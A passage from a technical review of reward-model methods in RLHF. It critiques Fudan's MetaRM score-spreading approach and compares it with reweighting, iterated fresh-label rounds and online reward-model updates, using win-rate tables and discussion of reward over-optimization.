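The sign is also wrong. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}$ but raises $\mathcal{J}$, so the two goals are compatible when the dot product is negative, not when it is large.

If the chosen response in a comparison leads by $d$, the pair pulls on the reward model with strength $\sigma(-d)$, which is 0.38 for a lead of 0.5. If the spreading step increases the lead to 0.7, the pull drops to 0.33. If it cuts the lead to 0.3, the pull rises to 0.43. So, setting aside changes in the direction of the pull, the comparisons that spreading helps count for less, and those it damages count for more. This is roughly the opposite of the team's explanation. The training objective is still sensible, since the reward model learns to match human preferences even after its scores have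 moved apart.

The finished reward model may not have more widely spread scores, because step 5 discards the spreading. If training could change only the overall scale of the scores, the human comparisons fit best at a scale of 2, and the spreading step always added 0.1, training would settle at 1.9, which the spreading step would temporarily raise to 2. The finished model would then have slightly smaller gaps between scores than an ordinary one. A network with billions of parameters may not behave this way, and the code may differ from the printed algorithm, but the formulas don't guarantee the wider spread that the method is meant to produce.

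The team observed wider gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt when using MetaRM. With an ordinary reward model, most gaps fell between 0 and 0.2 on a normalized scale from 0 to 1, while with MetaRM they were more spread out. This is hard to interpret because, after normalization, a few very large gaps can shrink all the others towards zero.

### The results by round

The team tested MetaRM on HH-RLHF dialogues and on OpenAI's summarization data. It kept the KL penalty and clipped rewards at 0.8. GPT-4 compared each round's policy with the SFT model on 100 prompts per task:

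| Wins / losses against SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44 / 12 | 65 / 4 | 69 / 3 | 64 / 5 | – |
| Helpfulness | 39 / 9 | 62 / 5 | 73 / 4 | 67 / 6 | – |
| Summaries | 51 / 38 | 55 / 30 | 67 / 19 | 78 / 17 | 72 / 20 |

Human judges gave similar results, with peaks of 72, 69 and 77 wins in the same rounds. Their agreement with GPT-4 is especially useful for the summaries, because GPT-4 was instructed to assess the potential harm of the two summaries rather than their quality.

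Dou and colleagues take the decline in the last round as a sign that the method has an upper limit. With 100 prompts, a drop of 5 or 6 wins could be chance, and ending each series at its first decline tends to make the last round look worse than it is. But wins fell in all three tasks and with both kinds of judge. In round four on HH-RLHF, the reward kept rising while perplexity became less steady, so the team warns that the reward may no longer be reliable. They acknowledge that developers still need evaluations by GPT-4 or people to know when to stop.

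The team then compared the best round for each task with a policy from ordinary PPO. The conference paper adds DPO:

| Wins / losses of the best round, judged by GPT-4 | Against ordinary PPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54 / 15 | 49 / 35 |
| Helpfulness | 65 / 5 | 58 / 7 |
| Summaries | 62 / 31 | 59 / 35 |

A further test used prompts from other datasets, OpenAssistant for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. MetaRM adapted the reward model to the policy's responses to these prompts, again without labels for the responses. Against the SFT model, the resulting policy won 48% of comparisons and lost 11% on helpfulness, and won 52% and lost 13% on harmlessness. Against ordinary PPO, it won 39% and lost 18% on helpfulness, and won 40% and lost 26% on harmlessness. If this test also used 100 prompts, the 14-point lead over PPO on harmlessness has a standard error of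 about 8 points, so that result is uncertain.

### The rounds without MetaRM

Choosing the best round after seeing the results favours MetaRM slightly, but not enough to explain a lead of 65 to 5. The number of rounds might explain it, because a policy after three or four rounds has had several times as much PPO training as one after a single run. In round one, MetaRM's reward curve nearly coincided with that of ordinary PPO, and the largest jumps on the dialogue tasks came in round two.

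The natural control is to set $\eta$ to zero, retraining the reward model on the human comparisons in the ordinary way and running PPO for the same number of rounds. The closest test in the conference paper used three values of $\eta$, the largest ten times the smallest. The average results barely differed from the main ones. Dou and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, but the results would look the same if the spreading step contributed little.

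They also measured the reward model's accuracy only on the original comparisons, where MetaRM did about as well as ordinary training. So the method does no harm there, but we don't know whether the reward model ranks the new responses correctly. A few hundred human labels on pairs of responses from a later policy could have settled that.

Spreading scores apart can help if the reward model ranks responses correctly. Razin and colleagues proved that when a reward model barely separates the policy's responses, both its own reward and the true reward rise slowly. The minimum time needed is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum. In their experiments, the policy improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were compressed than with less accurate ones. But a public reward model with the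 highest variance of those tested produced the largest gain in its own reward without a matching gain in true reward, because it was inaccurate. In a recipe like PPO-max, multiplying all scores by a constant wouldn't help, since reward normalization cancels it. MetaRM would have to widen the score gaps between responses to the same prompt relative to the differences between prompts.

### Reweighting the old labels

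Ackermann and colleagues ran the kind of control that is missing for MetaRM. Their method also retrains the reward model on the original comparisons between stages of PPO, but it gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. With $\pi_1$ as the SFT model and $\pi_i$ as the current policy, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}.$$

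A pair counts four times as much if both of its responses have become twice as likely. Human labels determine the direction of every preference, so this method has a better theoretical basis than spreading out the scores of unlabelled responses. Each stage also starts with a new critic and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model.

On summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, the average win rate against reference summaries over three runs rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with three stages. A large reward model stood in for human judges. To separate the ingredients, the researchers then tried parts of the method in single runs:

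| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| New critic and optimizer state, old reward model | 60.0% |
| New KL reference, old reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference produced about two-thirds of the gain without any change to the reward model. In the caption to its training curves, the Fudan team mentions a "dynamic KL penalty term" without defining it. If the team also moved the reference between rounds, that alone could explain much of MetaRM's improvement.

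The weights probably had less effect than you would expect from the formula. Products of many token probabilities vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to reduce the noise. A pair that has become 10⁴³ times less likely therefore keeps about 90% of its weight, so the weighting can't have changed the reward model's retraining data much.

They also tested a method that samples new responses from the policy and adds synthetic labels. It did worse than ordinary PPO on summaries, averaging 57.1% with large differences between runs.

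### New labels in every round

The more expensive solution is to have people label the new responses. Anthropic and Meta did this repeatedly for their early chat models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected labels on responses from its best current policy, according to *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025).

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human annotators and labelled responses to 1,000 prompts per round. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models trained on these labels had 70 million, both far smaller than anything in the Fudan work. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

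Fresh labels helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. When each round trained a reward model on only the latest 1,000 prompts and restarted the policy from the SFT model, the results were much better in round four than in round one. The true score turned negative in round one once the KL divergence passed about 200, but stayed positive in round four. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better still. Averaging the successive reward models did not work as well as pooling at this model size, though it came closer with 160-million-parameter models.

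Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they had over-optimized, partly because they had lost variety. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. MetaRM's gains on dialogue also peaked in round three, but its reward model received no new information about what people prefer.

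### Updating the reward model during training

Some recent methods update the reward model during policy training instead of between rounds. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) samples a group of responses to each prompt at every step and uses them to improve the reward model without human labels. It also describes R2M, which feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model so that the reward model can adapt with little compute. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is closer to conventional meta-learning. Its inner loop runs RLHF on individual tasks, and its outer loop adjusts a function that modifies the reward so that the function works across tasks.

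Continually updating the reward model doesn't always improve much on training it once. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested both approaches with a method called MetaRM, which is different from Fudan's method of the same name. The continually updated version scored 0.555 against 0.549 for the version trained once with one base model, and 0.636 against 0.627 with another. In these experiments, the learned reward supplemented a reward based on outcomes. When the researchers removed the outcome reward, results varied unpredictably across base models, even though the reward model was being updated as the policy changed.
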